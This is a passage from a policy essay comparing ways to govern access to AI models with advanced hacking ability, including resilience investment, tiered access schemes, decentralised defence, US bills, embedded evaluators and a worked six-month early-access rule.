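Supporters have two good replies. First, Hendrycks and colleagues don't promise a perfect barrier, and a group with eight smuggled chips could run far fewer copies of a model than one with thousands. Second, governments can also guard a step that better algorithms don't make easier. Making a virus requires materials and equipment as well as a design, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whatever software the customer used. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves support that kind of screening.

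Hacking has no equivalent step, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Open-weight models are also only about half a year behind the best models. The objection is therefore close to decisive against indefinite controls on hacking ability. It is weaker against a narrow ban on publishing expert-level virology models, since cures can take much longer to develop than attacks, and the ban would not be the only barrier.

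### Resilience without release controls

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience measures such as good backups for hospitals don't require anyone to decide who deserves them. They want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for finding flaws in systems that technology companies don't own. The Stimson Center suggests tools that detect an intruder's unusual behaviour, which can work even when nobody knows about the flaw the intruder used.

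Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction either, and they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They object most strongly when a government acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies that did not cause it, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The export controls of June 2026 fit that description well.

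Resilience is hard to organise, though. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with one letter, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals and water companies requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, and think this weakness helps explain why restrictions look attractive. They still prefer resilience, because a defence that relies on models being scarce could fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train them.

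### Can hospitals become resilient in time?

Operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave flaws unpatched for years or even decades. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to machines that have to run without interruption, software makers that have gone out of business, and equipment that works only with an old version of the software. They treat these delays as evidence that attackers will keep the advantage against such systems, however much AI helps defenders.

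A shortage of skilled attackers has also protected small organisations, allowing an obscure clinic with poor security to go unnoticed. Ee and Kraprayoon expect AI to end that protection quickly, but training enough security staff could take years even if clinics offered better pay.

Money is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, say that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 systems, and checking each one costs $40 with a small model. Checking them all would cost $40,000 with the small model and $1 million with Mythos. An attacker using a model as expensive as Mythos could pick one neglected system and check it for $1,000. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that this imbalance could leave defenders unable to afford the best AI while attackers still can.

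Supporters of resilience can answer that short restrictions don't solve the problem either. If a hospital needs five years to replace its old equipment, and an open-weight model arrives six months after a restricted one, the delay covers a tenth of the time the hospital needs. It therefore has to protect machines it can't repair, for example by disconnecting them from the internet, limiting which computers may contact them, and keeping offline copies of its records. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want national laboratories, AI developers and operators to build tools that recommend such measures when patching isn't feasible.

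This answer is right about the limits of restrictions, but resilience still takes time to build. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a think-tank report, is optimistic about defensive AI but still predicts a period of severe vulnerability before the new defences are in place. It adds that these defences have so far had their best results in pilots and controlled settings. Some hospitals will probably suffer attacks under any of these plans. A delay helps them mainly if the companies that supply and protect their systems use the time well.

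### Three levels of access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes combining restrictions with active help for defenders. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) introduced *differential access*, which means shaping who can use AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

A developer first grades its model from 0, for no hacking skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The model's overall grade is its highest grade in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is graded 5. The developer then considers how safely each possible user could handle the model and how much computer security, or society, depends on that user.

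For low-risk models, the developer should *promote access*, for example by publishing the model or paying defenders to adopt it. For riskier models, it should *manage access*, giving trusted defenders abilities that the public doesn't get. For the most dangerous, it should *deny by default* and admit only a few users, or in extreme cases only itself and governments. IAPS wants developers to keep reviewing these decisions, since more defenders could safely use a model once others have fixed the existing flaws.

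The main weakness of tiered access is that organisations able to handle a dangerous model safely tend to be rich and well protected already. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that badly designed tiers could widen the gap between defenders and invite legal action. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* doubts that tiers stop attackers at all. It cites Fugu, a system that its Japanese developer, Sakana AI, says matches Fable and Mythos.

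To narrow the gap between defenders, IAPS wants developers to favour organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms. It also suggests that whoever controls the most dangerous model could attack clients' systems, with the clients' permission, and tell them what to fix. This would spread protection widely but leave the power with whoever runs the tests. Courts and election offices might qualify as important to society, but the report's sample scheme reserves the top two tiers for software, security and infrastructure companies and for security researchers. A newspaper or opposition party would be in the lowest tier.

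Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to have more say in who gets access to restricted models, because it has classified intelligence about threats and only it can repair its own custom-built software. They propose that officials negotiate agreements giving priority agencies and contractors access to current and future models. Access to current models is reasonable, but automatic access to future ones would turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one.

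CSIS supports a shorter delay, with a 30-day government review before release. It wants organisations to spend the next few months strengthening their systems. Academics and non-profit groups would join a wider review after release, and Congress would help pay for repairs to open-source software and to the systems of small businesses and local utilities. Thirty days is too short to fix much, but long enough to test a model and start fixing the worst flaws. A fixed end date also makes it harder for the favoured organisations to keep their lead.

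### Tiers run by public bodies

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose taking decisions about access away from developers. Their first tier contains simple models for learning, which anyone could download and use anonymously. The second is for research and business, and its registration and monitoring requirements increase with a model's abilities. The third contains frontier models. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need could use these, through a service that records what the organisations do.

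An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest result on any of these criteria determines the tier, so a moderately capable system could be placed in the top tier if it can acquire resources and launch other AI agents by itself. Toh and Jain suggest national AI safety institutes as the independent body, with an international standards body modelled on the IETF, which publishes technical standards for the internet.

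The boundary between tiers is hard to set. If it stays at a fixed level of ability, more ordinary models will cross into the top tier as AI improves. If it moves with the frontier, abilities that are too dangerous for the second tier this year will enter it next year. The body could revise the boundary as society repairs its weaknesses, which is a better reason to move it than the release of a newer model. But the IETF can't force anyone to adopt its standards, and no new body could recall GLM-5.3.

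Public criteria would give a rejected organisation a basis for contesting the decision. They would not guarantee that the decision was independent, because a national institute answers to the government, whose opponents may want access.

### Protection without a chosen protector

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for faster progress on technologies that favour defence and don't depend on a central authority, so that nobody has to choose the protectors. His examples include encryption and cleaner indoor air, which slows the spread of any airborne disease. An air filter works as well for a dissident as for a minister, and no official can withdraw it because of what its owner writes.

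This approach doesn't entrench anyone's power, but it may be too slow. Some defences take years to develop, and there may never be a good defence against a few attacks. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepts that very fast AI progress might require stronger measures. As a last resort, he suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

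Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips that need regular authorisation, but their version could disable particular chips in the wrong hands. Under Buterin's proposal, a single approval would cover every machine, so nobody could switch off rivals' machines while keeping those of a favoured company or army running. His version protects much better against abuse, but withholding approval would also stop useful work everywhere, and the scheme depends on nearly all the world's chipmakers and governments taking part.

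### Sharing access among rivals

Forethought starts from the danger of a coup and recommends different rules for different capabilities. It wants AI that is good at political strategy to be available to the public wherever possible. If that is too dangerous, legislators from all parties, auditors, the developer's staff and even foreign governments should still have it. Hacking abilities should go first to people who secure critical systems, and several groups should monitor them. Weapons design should stay secret, but several government bodies should oversee it.

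Forethought also proposes rules on how AI is used. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, governments should not use AI for partisan purposes, and armies should buy from several suppliers. Developers would train their models to refuse to help with a coup and would log how their own staff use them.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, as Forethought admits. It replies that some of them, including contract terms built into the technology, need another party's consent to change. Safeguards might also prevent leaders from seeing an opportunity. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports both sides. Anthropic kept its two limits, but the government punished the company and turned to other suppliers. Having several suppliers protects an army from one company's hidden control, but it also lets a government look for a company that sets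 no limits. A law that binds every supplier would remove that option.

| Proposal | Who chooses | Main criterion | How long | Oversight | Courts, opposition and press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Governments for chips, companies for customers | Identity and legitimate use | As long as the danger lasts | Government tests, liability | Apply like other customers |
| Differential access | The developer | Safe handling and importance | Until the developer revises the tiers | The developer monitors users | Mostly in the lowest tier |
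| Short delay | Government and developer | How dangerous the model is | Weeks or months | Wider review after release | Wait for release |
| Resilience | Nobody | None | No restricted period | Ordinary laws and budgets | Same access as everyone |
| Decentralised defence | Nobody | Tools must favour defence | No restricted period | No central overseer | Same protection as everyone |
| Public tiers | An independent body | Capability, autonomy, field and purpose | Until the body moves the boundary | The body audits developers | Must show a legitimate need |
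| Sharing among rivals | Governments and developers, under contracts and laws | Type of capability | As long as it could help a coup | Several independent monitors | Legislators of all parties, and others where safe |

These plans have much more detail on checking the people who get access than on hearing complaints from those who don't. A combination would work better than any one of them. Resilience and decentralised tools should provide most of the protection. There should also be short delays for new hacking abilities, and permanent limits only where a physical bottleneck makes them enforceable.

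### What is in force and what Congress is considering

By December 2026, outsiders had more ways to watch AI developers than a year earlier, but mostly with the developers' permission. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

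Under these arrangements, evaluators examine the leading companies but can't order them to share a model or stop using it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

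*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least demanding. It relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Congress moves at tech pace* records that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an earlier version on 23 July. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Such a threshold soon becomes outdated, because if the operations needed for a given capability fall sixfold each year, a capability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today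 would take only 0.5 × 10²⁶ a year later. That version's higher tiers depended on how much a developer had spent on AI over three years, which is a more reliable way to keep covering the largest companies.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The law would be fairer than private requests and sudden letters only if it gave companies a clear standard and a way to challenge a refusal.

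The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The government could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which would restrict both the size of its lead and how it uses that lead. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models continue to trail the best models by as much as they do now, they would match today's best hacking models about a year before those measures took effect.

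Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, puts tighter limits on officials. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement would have made the June order against Fable 5 much harder to impose. But safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

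In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei supports mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would bind the leading company and give evaluators time to examine the model before it sped up the company's research, but it would not stop the company from giving the model to selected customers. Axios reported in December that the presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. His complaint has some force if smaller developers face the same costs, but a waiting period for much stronger models would mainly affect the leaders.

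All of these measures put some limits on developers as well as outsiders. They put fewer limits on the government, which would gain new powers under all three bills, and on the selected organisations that receive a model early. None of their main provisions gives an opposition party, court or newspaper access to the same models.

### A six-month rule for 200 organisations

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that finds software flaws far better than any model on sale. It gives the model to 200 organisations for six months and then releases it to everyone with safeguards. To qualify for early access, an organisation must maintain software that at least a million people use, or protect at least 20 hospitals, utilities or similar bodies. It must also be able to fix serious flaws within 60 days. An independent panel hears appeals and reserves nine places for applicants who win.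 One more place goes to a non-profit group that checks the phones of journalists and activists for spyware.

| Rule | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month limit | Members keep the model to themselves for years | The same members may get the next model first |
| Published criteria | The developer quietly favours its customers and allies | Criteria can still suit large companies |
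| Independent appeal | A mistake or grudge shuts out a qualified defender | Some defenders never learn that they could apply |
| Public-interest access | People at risk from their own government have no defender with the model | The government still has more computers, more files and the police |

Published criteria still leave the developer some discretion. If 600 organisations qualify for 190 places, it could choose the 190 that buy most from it. A lottery among equally useful applicants would prevent this. The appeal also has to be quick. A panel that decides in 14 days uses up about 8% of the head start, while a court that takes a year would rule long after everyone else had the model.

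The non-profit group helps people who can't safely apply for access themselves. An activist can hand the group a phone without giving the developer a name. The group could also publish what it learns about the model's abilities, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer and officials for that information.

Even with the time limit, the 200 members could stay ahead of the public permanently. If the developer finishes a new model every three months and applies the rule to each one, the members will always have two models that nobody else can use, and the public will stay six months behind. To prevent this, the developer should have to choose the members again for each model and show which repairs need the delay.

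Wider access also increases the risk of theft. Suppose each organisation has 25 users, and a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over any one account in a given month. With 200 organisations, and so 5,000 accounts, the developer should expect about three thefts in six months, and the chance of at least one is 95%. With 50 organisations, that chance would still be 53%. The developer can reduce the damage by monitoring accounts and cutting off stolen ones, but it can't assume that only the people it chose will use the model.

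The four rules do not cover two further harms. First, a member that also spies on foreign networks could keep the flaws it finds secret, unless the terms require it to report them to the software's maker. Second, by July the developer may have a stronger model that only its own staff can use. Embedded evaluators could report on that model, and Amodei's waiting period could delay its use in research, but the 200 organisations would have no say in what the developer did with it.
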